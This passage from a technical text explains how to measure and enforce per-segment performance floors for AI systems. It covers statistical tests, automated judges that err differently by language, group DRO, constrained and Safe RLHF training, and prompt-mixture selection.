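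A company with 4,000 Spanish conversations a month can easily find 600 to label, but one with 400 a month needs six weeks to collect that many. Translating English requests is quicker but can give a different result, as with the quantised model whose score fell far more on questions translated into Swahili than on questions written in it. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so 600 conversations from 50 customers give a less precise estimate than 600 from different customers.

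### False alarms and the lowest score

Suppose an assistant works in 20 languages and scores exactly at the floor in each. If the team tests every language for a shortfall at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, as for success metrics. Here it lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.25%, but stricter tests miss more real problems. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a language at 76% is below the 80% floor, the team would need about 1,370 cases in that language instead of 650. Retesting only the languages that fail, on new cases, often takes fewer cases. A language exactly at the floor fails both tests with probability 0.05², so if all 20 languages were at the floor, the chance that any would fail both is about 5%.

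If a candidate must instead be shown to be above the floor for each language, the 5% threshold needs no correction, for the same reason as with guardrails. But it is then harder for a good candidate to pass. With a true score of 84% in every language, a floor of 80% and 580 cases per language, a candidate would pass all 20 tests only about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,430 cases per language, or 28,500 in total.

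A team that skips formal tests and looks only at the lowest score will also be misled. If the true score is 84% in all 20 languages and each has 40 test cases, the lowest measured score will average about 73%, and all 20 languages will score 80% or more only about 2% of the time. The lowest score is biased downward because it comes from the language whose test cases happened to produce the most failures. With 580 cases per language, the lowest score would average about 81%.

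### Pooling information across segments

A team can steady small-segment scores by moving each one towards the overall average, and moving the noisiest ones furthest. For segment g with measured score m_g, a standard version is

$$\hat{s}_g = B_g\, m_g + (1 - B_g)\,\bar{m}, \qquad B_g = \frac{V}{V + e_g^2}$$

Here m̄ is the average over segments, V is the variance of the true scores between segments, and e_g is the standard error of the segment's own score. When a segment has little data, e_g is large and B_g is small, so the estimate relies mostly on the other segments. The estimate is usually more accurate on average than the segment's own score, and it corrects much of the bias in the lowest score.

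Pooling can also hide the failures that floors are supposed to prevent. Suppose the 20 languages average 86%, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. In one language, the assistant's true score is 64%, and it also scores 64% on 40 test cases. The standard error is 7.6 points, so B_g is 16 / (16 + 57.6), or 0.22, and the pooled estimate is 81%. The language seems to pass the 80% floor, although its true score is 16 points below it. With the same score on 600 cases, the pooled estimate would be 68%.

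The method assumes that segments resemble one another, but a floor is meant to protect a segment that may differ from the rest. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models, which pool information similarly, may give more accurate estimates, but they prefer confidence intervals, partly because these are easier to evaluate ethically. Pooled estimates can help a team decide where to collect more data, but the decision about a floor should be based on the segment's own cases.

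### Who bears the burden of proof

When 40 cases can't settle whether a segment meets its floor, the gate still has to accept or reject the candidate. Himmelreich and colleagues propose an optimist's rule, which presumes that every group meets the standard until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist's rule, which presumes that some group falls short. For a group with n cases and measured score m, the bounds are

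$$\text{optimist: } m + 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}} \qquad\quad \text{pessimist: } m - 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

A candidate passes if the relevant bound is at or above the floor in every group. Choosing which bound to use is the same as choosing between inferiority and non-inferiority tests for guardrails.

If the assistant solves 84% of 40 Spanish conversations, the bounds are 93.5% and 74.5%. With a floor of 80%, it passes under the optimist's rule and fails under the pessimist's. The optimist would accept as few as 28 correct out of 40, or 70%. The pessimist would require 36, which an assistant with a true score of 84% achieves only about 21% of the time. (The formula breaks down in tiny groups, because three correct answers out of three give a margin of zero. An exact calculation shows that ruling out a score of 80% or less takes at least 14 correct answers in a row.)

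Like an inferiority test, the optimist's rule can reward a team for collecting less data, while the pessimist's rule usually rewards collecting more. When Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on growing amounts of data from the critical groups in 18 datasets, even the optimist's bound tended to rise. But those models improved as they got more training data, which would not happen if a team only added test cases for a finished model.

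Himmelreich and colleagues also insist that the standard must not be lower for disadvantaged groups, and they criticise an earlier rule that multiplies each group's gap from the average by the group's share of the population. For candidate A, Spanish is 24.4 points from the overall average, but multiplying by its 4% share reduces that gap to 0.98, so a limit of one point would let candidate A through.

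The pessimist's rule may suit riskier uses better. A team could apply it where failures do serious harm, and elsewhere use the optimist's rule with a deadline for collecting more cases.

### When the worst-off group keeps changing

When groups are small, even which group is worst off can change from one run to the next. Tomar compared pairs of ordinary models with complete demographic data, where the two runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The group with the lowest accuracy changed in 58.4% of pairs. The seed also determined which rows of data each run sampled, so this figure measures how often the result changes when the whole audit is repeated, and part of that change comes from sampling.

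Tomar then looked at *threshold optimisation*, which gives each group its own cutoff to equalise error rates. In some cases this narrowed a gap by race or sex but lowered the worst group's accuracy. In 73.4% of those cases, the worst-off group was different from the ordinary model's. That is 15 points above the rerun figure, and only those 15 points can count as an effect of the method.

The size of the harm depends heavily on the accuracy measure. Plain accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Balanced accuracy is the average of two numbers, the model's accuracy on people whose true answer is yes and its accuracy on people whose true answer is no. If 10% of a group have high incomes, a model that predicts "no" for everyone has 90% plain accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy. Threshold optimisation aimed for high balanced accuracy, while the other methods aimed for high plain accuracy.

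| Loss from threshold optimisation | Whole population | Worst race-by-sex group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 13.3 points | 13.3 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 5.7 points | 3.2 points |

*Results from Tomar.*

By either measure, the worst group lost no more than everyone else, and Tomar concludes that the method levelled everybody down. When individual groups were followed, the hardest-hit one fell a median of 7.6 points further than the population in plain accuracy, but that figure is the largest of about a dozen noisy differences, so it has the same bias as the lowest score. Two ordinary runs with different seeds produced a gap of 5.6 points. In balanced accuracy, the gap was 5.6 points for threshold optimisation and 6.2 for the ordinary runs, so the harm no longer appeared concentrated in one group.

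### Missing and wrong segment labels

A team can't score a segment without knowing which cases belong to it. Companies often don't record race or disability, and customers may decline to disclose them. Tomar found that hiding some or all of these labels changed which method an audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%. However, Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and kept them for the evaluation, so the result doesn't show that a team can measure a segment without labels.

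When software infers segment labels, its errors can hide the worst cases. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that language-identification software can mislabel text that mixes languages. Suppose a fifth of the support assistant's Spanish requests mix Spanish and English, and the assistant solves 60% of those and 90% of the rest, for a true Spanish score of 84%. If the software labels every mixed request as English, the measured Spanish score rises to 90%, and the English score barely changes because that segment is so large.

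Mislabelling even a small share of a large segment can distort the results for a small one. If the software wrongly labels 1% of the other requests as Spanish, about a fifth of the "Spanish" segment will not be Spanish. A team can limit this problem by checking a sample of labels by hand and reporting cases with unknown or doubtful labels as a separate segment.

### Automated judges that err differently by language

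Marking thousands of conversations by hand is expensive, so many teams use a language model as a judge. If the judge's errors differ by language, a single floor sets a different standard for each. Let a be the share of good answers that the judge approves and b the share of bad answers that it approves. A segment with true score s then has a measured score of

$$m = a\,s + b\,(1 - s)$$

Suppose a judge approves 95% of good answers in every language, but approves 5% of bad answers in English and 30% in Yoruba. A measured score of 80% then means a true score of 83% in English and 77% in Yoruba.

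The best judges have become much more consistent across languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o, judge the same correct answers in several languages. The agreement between a model's verdicts across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, Liu, Fan and Fu (2026) report 0.95 for GPT-6.1 on a different task, with its verdicts in other languages matching its English ones 97.8% of the time. Jev, a judge that outputs probabilities instead of text and costs between 1/31 and 1/61 as much as GPT-6.1, matched its own English verdicts 93.4% of the time on average but only 77.5% in Yoruba.

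That task was checking multiple-choice answers, which leaves less room for interpretation than judging a support conversation. A consistent judge also isn't necessarily the most accurate one. GPT-6.1 had a balanced accuracy of 79.2% at detecting invented facts in summaries, compared with 85.9% for Jev.

The direction of the error varies too. In languages with little training text, Jev mainly accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English, while a third judge, Qwen3.8-27B, mainly rejected right ones. Zhou and colleagues gave eight automated evaluators identical content in 23 languages, and the evaluators gave higher scores in languages with less training data. The prompted judges' scores differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. But in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly gave lower scores than native speakers did in ten African languages, and the gap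 varied by language. A team therefore can't apply the same correction to every judge.

Common ways of checking a judge, such as counting how often it picks the better of two answers, can miss these errors. A judge that adds half a point to every Hindi answer will still rank two Hindi answers correctly, but more Hindi answers will clear a fixed cutoff. One evaluator that Zhou and colleagues tested picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, yet with the same cutoff it accepted 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones.

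Another check is to run the judge several times. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked passages in AI-generated stories, and repeated runs assigned the same category 87.5% of the time on average. But in Hausa, its exact-match score against human markings was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement between the humans was also lower than agreement between the judge's runs, so the difficulty of the task may explain part of the mismatch.

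The judge's verdicts therefore need to be compared with human verdicts in each language, as *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) also recommends. These comparisons are often too small. In *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026), people confirmed 104 of a judge's 117 verdicts (88.9%), but that is only about 17 verdicts for each of seven languages. At that size, the margin of error for one language is about 15 points either way. *IndicSafe* (2026) had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 outputs, balanced across languages. Results should be reported separately for each language, because an overall figure can hide poor agreement in one of them. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges typically agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but noticeably less in Igbo.

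Once a team has estimated a and b for a language, it can correct the measured score:

$$s = \frac{m - b}{a - b}$$

In the Yoruba example, the denominator is 0.65. Dividing by it makes the sampling error about one and a half times as large, so the team needs more than twice as many cases for the same precision, plus extra to cover the uncertainty in a and b. Comparing two versions with the same judge cancels some of the error, provided a and b are the same for both, but the measured loss is then smaller than the true loss. A true 20-point drop in Yoruba would measure as 13 points, and a loss limit of 3 measured points would allow a true loss of about 4.6 points.

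## Building limits and floors into training and selection

An acceptance gate can only choose among the versions an optimiser produces. If the optimiser improves only the average, it may produce a hundred candidates that all fail the floor for Spanish. Developers can reduce that risk by putting the floor into the training objective, or into the rule that picks a prompt from a pool. They still need to test the finished version, because a limit that holds on the training data may not hold on new requests.

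### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, trains a model to do as well as possible on whichever group it handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the method practical for large neural networks. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over all examples. Group DRO instead solves

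$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g for the average loss on the training examples from group g. This is the training counterpart of choosing the candidate with the best worst-segment score. The average loss under any mix of the groups is at most the loss of the worst one, so a change in the mix of traffic cannot push the average above that maximum.

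Training only on the worst group at each step tends to be unstable, because the worst group keeps changing. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight and adjust the weights gradually. In simplified form:

1. Every group starts with the same weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. The program measures the model's loss on some examples from each group.
3. It raises the weights of the groups with high loss, using the formula below.
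4. It updates the model, multiplying each example's gradient by its group's weight, and returns to step 2.

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_k q_k\, e^{\eta L_k}}$$

Here q_g is the weight of group g, and η sets how fast the weights change. Suppose the support assistant starts with candidate A's failure rates of 8%, 17%, 20% and 36%, and η is 1. The Spanish weight rises from 25% to 29% after one step, and would reach 71% after ten if the failure rates stayed the same. In ordinary training, the Spanish weight would stay at 4%. In practice, the Spanish failure rate should fall as its weight grows, and the weight then shifts to whichever group has the highest failure rate.

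The method needs a group label for every training example but not for live requests. It takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

### Why large models also needed strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on tasks where a shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model has to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. In MultiNLI, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words like "never", so a model can learn to rely on those words.

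With the usual settings, group DRO did little for CelebA and MultiNLI. Large networks can memorise their training data, and here both methods got nearly every training example right, even in the smallest groups. Every group's training loss was then close to zero and the errors appeared only on new examples, so the training losses didn't show which groups needed more weight.

The remedy was stronger *regularisation*, which is any method that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. One form is a penalty on large weights, which Sagawa and colleagues made 10,000 times stronger than the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times stronger for CelebA. Another is stopping training early, which worked better for MultiNLI.

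| Test accuracy (%) | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, usual settings | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI, usual settings | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
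| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

*Results from Sagawa and colleagues.*

Regularisation alone made the model much less accurate on waterbirds on land. When a model can't fit every training example, ordinary training lets most of the errors fall on the smallest group. Group DRO spreads the errors more evenly, but lowers average accuracy by about one to two points on CelebA and MultiNLI.

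Small groups are also easier to memorise. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

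A simpler method is to sample every group equally often. After tuning, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO, and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 88.9%. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, because the model fitted the rare group very closely at the expense of the others. Equal sampling is simple enough to try first, but it may not work.

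Language models also need regularisation. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tests a newer variant on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With stronger regularisation, the gap between the highest and lowest group losses narrowed by about a third, from about 0.12 to 0.08, although the paper describes the reduction as roughly a half.

### When the highest loss is misleading

Group DRO uses the loss to identify the group that most needs help. This can mislead it in speech recognition, where a common training loss, CTC, tends to be larger for longer recordings. A language with long recordings can then attract weight even if the model recognises it well. *CTC-DRO* (2025) reports one set of languages in which ordinary training gave a character error rate of 66.9% on the worst language, Cantonese. Plain group DRO raised that to 105.4% and the average error from 19.5% to 38.8%. (The rate can exceed 100% because wrongly inserted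 characters count as errors.) The paper's remedy is to compare losses on matched lengths of audio and to smooth the changes in weight.

Dividing the data into very fine groups can also lower performance. In an experiment on cell images, *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) compares grouping by cell line with grouping by the laboratory plate that held the cells, which gives much finer groups. When the weights moved fast, the model scored 52.5% with cell lines and 42.3% with plates. A team that makes every combination of language, topic and subscription plan a separate group could have the same problem.

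Some groups have a high loss because their inputs are hard for any model. If no version of the assistant could solve more than 83% of technical faults, group DRO might keep adding weight to them without any benefit, and the other segments would suffer. Researchers in *multi-group learning* instead aim to do nearly as well on each group as the best available model for that group. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, works out how much data this takes. For a group with share γ of the population, the number of examples the general method needs grows with 1/γ², so a share of 4% multiplies the requirement by 625. If each input belongs to only a few groups and a program can list them, the requirement grows with 1/γ, and the same share multiplies it by 25.

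*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares Group DRO with other ways of stopping image models from relying on shortcuts. Group DRO usually beat DFR, which corrects the model with a small subset of the data, but it took longer and generally gained less than two other methods, RR-ClArC and CFKD. On one artificial dataset, the model at first misclassified nearly all of the minority images. Group DRO corrected about half of these but lowered accuracy for the majority.

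Privacy protection can cancel the extra weight that group DRO gives to examples from the groups where the model does worst. Private training *clips* each example's gradient, shrinking it if it exceeds a set size, so that no one person's data has much influence. In *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026) avoid much of this conflict by drawing more examples from the worst-performing groups and adjusting the clipping size for each group. They report higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods, with no loss in average accuracy.

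Group DRO can also help language models with hard problems. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that sorts mathematics problems into groups by how often the model has recently solved them, then gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. In a preliminary study, accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with an existing form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new method. In the main experiments, a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was right, and the share solved rose by 5 to 7 points for all three model sizes tested.

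These scores come from the best point in each training run, so they are probably too high. The groups are also defined by difficulty rather than by type of user. A hard Spanish request would be grouped with hard English ones, so the gain doesn't show whether results improved for any particular language, topic or customer group.

### Penalties that grow until the model meets a limit

Group DRO keeps working on the worst group even when every group is comfortably above its floor. *Constrained training* stops pushing once the model is within the limit. Let J be the objective, C the quantity to limit and d the limit:

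$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \le d$$

The usual way to solve this is to subtract a penalty, with a weight λ called a *multiplier*:

$$J(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(C(\theta) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the model at the current λ and updating λ according to how far the model is from the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C(\theta) - d)\big)$$

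λ grows while C is above the limit, so the penalty counts for more in the next round, and shrinks towards zero while C is below it. Suppose an assistant may break a privacy rule in at most 2% of test conversations, η is 10, and λ starts at zero. If the rates at five successive checks are 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1.5%, λ becomes 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55.

The team therefore sets the limit in units it understands, and a suitable weight is found during training. To enforce floors, the team gives each segment its own multiplier, which grows while the segment is below its floor. A segment that stays above its floor ends up with a multiplier of zero, so it has no extra influence on training.

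Panaganti and colleagues' second method controls computation by letting the number of attempts vary between problems while using a multiplier to hold the average at four. The multiplier sets a penalty for each attempt, which rises whenever the run exceeds that average. The run then makes fewer attempts at problems the model has nearly mastered and more at those where results vary. The gains were about as large as those from changing the weights.

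A multiplier reacts only after a breach, so a run can overshoot the limit and swing back. Like fixed weights, it can also miss the best candidate that meets the limit. In the earlier example, candidate P scored 90 for quality and 60 for speed, R scored 60 and 90, and Q scored 74 on both. If speed must be at least 70, Q is the best choice. But at a multiplier of 1, P and R tie at 80, ahead of Q at 78. The process can alternate between P and R, meeting the limit on average even though P breaks it. Real training changes a model in small steps, so the jumps are usually less extreme. Developers should still test the version they plan to release, since an average over the last part of training could hide a breach.

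### Limiting each group's loss under pruning

Earlier experiments showed that pruning can damage some groups far more than others. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, use multipliers to prevent this. For each group, they limit how much more accuracy it may lose than the model as a whole:

$$\psi_g = \big(\text{accuracy lost by group } g\big) - \big(\text{accuracy lost overall}\big) \le \varepsilon$$

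With ε at 1 point, a group may lose up to 5 points if the whole model loses 4.

Accuracy is hard to train on because it changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong, and gives no gradient in between. Hashemizadeh and colleagues therefore use the smoother loss to update the model and each group's actual accuracy to update its multiplier. A small group may have only a few examples in each batch, so they estimate its accuracy from a store of recent results. The method adds almost no computing time and works with hundreds of groups.

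In one test, they removed 90% of the weights from a model that predicts race from photographs of faces. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy for people labelled "Others" had fallen about 10 points more than overall accuracy. The new limits consistently reduced such gaps, but only on the training images. None of the methods they tried, including their own, reliably did so on unseen images. They believe they were the first to document this failure. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar problem before they added regularisation, when low losses on the training data did not carry over to new examples.

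Even if the limits held on new data, they would only keep each group's loss close to the average loss. If pruning lowered the whole model's score by 20 points, every group could lose 20 and pass, unless the team also set an absolute floor. A group can also fail after a trivial loss if the average rises. With ε at 2 points, the support assistant's candidate B would fail because Spanish fell by 1 point while the average rose by 1.8, a difference of 2.8.

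### Separating helpfulness from harm

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If one reward covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, a somewhat harmful answer can still score highly by being very helpful.

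*Safe RLHF* (2023) separates the two. It trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a *cost model* on judgements of harm. It then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer, and r and c are the reward and cost that the two models assign. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes how the method alternates between training the language model and adjusting a multiplier. A further penalty limits how far the language model drifts from its starting point.

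The limit applies to an average, so it has the same weakness as any aggregate score. In this system, an answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. Extra caution on harmless requests can therefore offset one very dangerous answer. The cost is also a model's prediction, so the limit doesn't cover kinds of harm that the cost model fails to recognise.

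Later methods change different parts of the design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other methods, RAD and SafeDPO. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, which addresses the problem of one dangerous answer among many safe ones. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with simpler supervised training. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model writes its answer.

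Averaging also affects whose preferences count. If most of the people who compare answers prefer one style, a single reward model mainly learns that style. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes a method that learns separate rewards for each pattern of preference. In a controlled experiment, the method narrowed the gaps between groups and matched each group's preferences more accurately.

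### Mixing prompts to protect the worst group

Teams that use another company's model usually can't change its weights, but they can choose its system prompt. Sometimes no single prompt suits every group. Suppose there are two equally large groups and two prompts, with these losses:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
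| Each prompt for half of requests | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

*Invented example.*

If the system picks a prompt at random for each request, the worst group's expected loss drops from 0.5 to 0.3 and the average stays the same. If a share w of requests goes to Prompt 1, the two groups have expected losses of 0.5 − 0.4w and 0.1 + 0.4w. These are equal when w is one half, and any other share raises one group's expected loss above 0.3.

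The mixture limits a group's expected loss, but each request still goes to a prompt with a loss of either 0.1 or 0.5, so a person who asks the same question twice may get a good answer and then a poor one. Assigning prompts to users instead of requests would be worse in one respect, because half of each group would get the bad prompt every time. Okoroafor also treats this inconsistency as a practical concern, and includes a method that always gives the same patient the same prediction.

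If the system could recognise the groups reliably, it could use Prompt 1 for group 1 and Prompt 2 for group 2, and each group would have a loss of 0.1. Mixing is therefore most useful when the system can't tell which group a request belongs to.

### Fifty-five prompts and 24 groups

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested mixtures on a much larger scale in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*. They wanted a model to answer a question equally well however people phrase it, so they took 60 medical questions and 60 consumer finance questions and wrote each in 24 ways. The finance versions varied the language (English or Chinese), the asker's financial literacy and assets (each high or low), and the way of asking (direct, confused or mistaken). Each of the 24 combinations is a group.

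GPT-5.4 wrote 55 system prompts for each domain, in 11 families with aims such as completeness or practical detail, and the researchers reviewed them. Five models answered every version of every question with every prompt: Qwen3.6 Plus, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, GLM-5, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 4 Scout. This produced 792,000 answers. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each one on three metrics:

- *dilution*, or how far the answer leaves out or weakens important information
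- *completeness*
- *actionability*, or how well the reader could act on the answer

Lower scores are better on all three, so they serve as losses. With 24 groups and three metrics, each prompt has 72 average losses. The method looks for the mixture of prompts whose largest expected loss is as small as possible:

$$\min_{w,\,t}\ t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i L_{i,k} \le t \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad \bar{L}(w) \le 1.005\,\bar{L}_{\text{avg}}$$

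w_i is the share of requests that go to prompt i. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. L_{i,k} is the loss of prompt i on group-metric pair k, and t is a ceiling on the mixture's expected loss for all 72 pairs. The last condition keeps the mixture's mean loss within 0.5% of the mean for the single prompt with the best average. The mean loss is therefore the guardrail, while the loss on the worst pair is the target to be minimised. All the expressions are sums of shares times known numbers, so this is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve exactly without training anything.

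Xu and colleagues chose the shares using 20 questions per domain and tested them on the other 40. They compared the mixture with three ways of choosing a single prompt. The first picks the prompt with the lowest average loss, the second picks the prompt whose worst loss is lowest, and the third, Prompt Risk Control, uses a statistical bound.

| Selection method | Mean of all 72 pairs | Mean of the worst quarter | Worst pair |
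|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with lowest average loss | 12.9% | 11.9% | 12.2% |
| Prompt with lowest worst loss | 12.2% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Prompt Risk Control | 12.7% | 11.1% | 11.2% |
| Mixture with limit on mean loss | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |

*Reduction in loss compared with no mitigation, averaged over five models and two domains. Xu and colleagues report the bottom row; the other rows are calculated from their test scores.*

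Most of the improvement comes from using any well-chosen prompt, and the mixture adds about one to two percentage points for the worst-served pairs. For the worst quarter, the mixture beat all three single-prompt methods in all ten combinations of model and domain, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

The result for the single worst pair is less certain. The mixture did slightly worse than the prompt with the lowest average loss for GLM-5 on medical questions (2.305 against 2.300) and DeepSeek on finance (1.458 against 1.450). Against the prompt with the lowest worst loss, it tied for Qwen on medical questions and did worse for Qwen on finance (1.513 against 1.475). It also did slightly worse than Prompt Risk Control for DeepSeek on finance. Over all ten combinations, only its advantage over Prompt Risk Control was statistically significant for the worst pair.

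One reason may be that each loss used to choose the shares is an average over only 20 answers, so the program partly fits noise. For Gemma on finance, the mixture's worst loss exceeded its mean by 0.19 on the selection questions and by 0.35 on the test questions. A mixture is guaranteed to do at least as well as the best single prompt within the same limit on the mean, but only on the data used to choose it.

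The limit on the mean seems worth having. Without it, the mixture had a lower worst loss in six of the ten combinations but a higher mean in eight. Even with the limit, slightly more individual scores got worse than got better compared with the prompt with the lowest average loss, but the improvements were larger, so the mean hardly changed.

Each mixture used between two and six prompts. For GLM-5 on medical questions, one prompt was better on dilution and completeness and the other on actionability, so a single prompt combining their strengths might also work. A team may not need all 55 prompts. Expanding the pool from 5 to 55 improved the worst loss on the test questions, and pools of 25 gave 61% of that improvement in finance and 81% in medicine.

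The scores depend on an automated judge. A trained finance annotator agreed with the judge on 80% to 92% of 250 answers, depending on the metric. Xu and colleagues do not report agreement by language, so the judge might have been stricter in one language than in the other. The clearest difference between groups, in both domains, was that people who seemed to know less got less complete answers. The researchers consider this the main fairness concern, because those people are the least able to notice what is missing.

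### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo and colleagues introduced Prompt Risk Control in 2024. It uses a calibration set to calculate an upper bound on each prompt's risk, which should hold with high probability, and selects a prompt whose bound is acceptable. In their comparison, Xu and colleagues measured risk as the average loss among the worst quarter of a prompt's answers and used the method to pick the prompt with the lowest bound. Because they compared 55 prompts, they applied a Bonferroni correction to the bounds.

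Unlike the mixture, this gives a team a statement about future answers with a known chance of being wrong. That probability holds only if the calibration answers are independent and resemble live traffic. Xu and colleagues don't claim it for their own data, because the 24 versions of a question are closely related.

The bound also covers the worst answers across all groups, rather than the answers in the worst group. With 24 equally common groups, each supplies about 4% of the answers, so even if all of one group's answers were in the worst quarter, they would make up only a sixth of that quarter. A prompt that improves poor answers in the other 23 groups could therefore have a low bound even if it does badly on this one. On medical questions, the prompt that Prompt Risk Control chose for DeepSeek had a lower mean loss than the prompt with the lowest average in the selection data (1.868 against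 1.927), but its worst pair had a higher loss (2.250 against 2.211). To protect a small segment in this way, a team needs a separate bound for that segment and enough examples from it to make the bound useful.

### How GEPA keeps specialists and then drops them

The prompt optimiser GEPA also protects unusual tasks, but only during its search. For each validation task, it records which prompts in the pool achieved the highest score. It sets aside prompts that others make redundant, then picks a parent at random from the rest. Each prompt's chance of being picked is proportional to the number of tasks on which it is best or tied for best.

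Suppose the support team validates prompts on 24 English conversations and one Spanish one. Prompt M solves all the English conversations but fails the Spanish one. Prompt N solves 20 of the English conversations and the Spanish one. M is best or tied on 24 conversations and N on 21, so N has a 47% chance of becoming the next parent. Its Spanish instructions can then pass into new prompts, one of which might also match M's results in English.

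If GEPA finds no such prompt before its budget runs out, it returns M, which averages 96% to N's 84%, and customers never benefit from N's Spanish instructions. Even during the search, GEPA does not protect requirements that no validation task measures.

A team can correct this without changing the search. GEPA's pool contains several prompts with a score on every validation task, so the team can discard those that miss a floor and choose the one with the best average from the rest. It could also apply the linear program to the pool, since the program works with prompts from any source. But the only evidence that N is better in Spanish is a single conversation, so the team has to test the pool on a much larger Spanish sample before applying the floor.

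## Accepting or rejecting changes in a repeated optimisation loop

A gate that works for one release can fail when an optimiser proposes hundreds of candidates in a row. The more candidates a loop tries, the more likely one of them is to win by luck. The loop usually scores them all on the same validation set, so it gradually adapts to that set. A series of losses, each too small to block a release, can add up to a large one.

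### How loops select lucky scores

Suppose a prompt optimiser tests 50 candidates on the same 200 conversations, and every candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. Each candidate's result differs from the incumbent's on 20 conversations, and is equally likely to be better or worse on each of them. A gate that keeps any candidate with a higher score has a 41% chance of accepting each one. If the candidates' results are independent, the best of the 50 will beat the incumbent by about 10 conversations on average, or 5 percentage points. This gain would disappear on new conversations. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of the candidate that received it, an effect decision theorists call the *optimiser's curse*.

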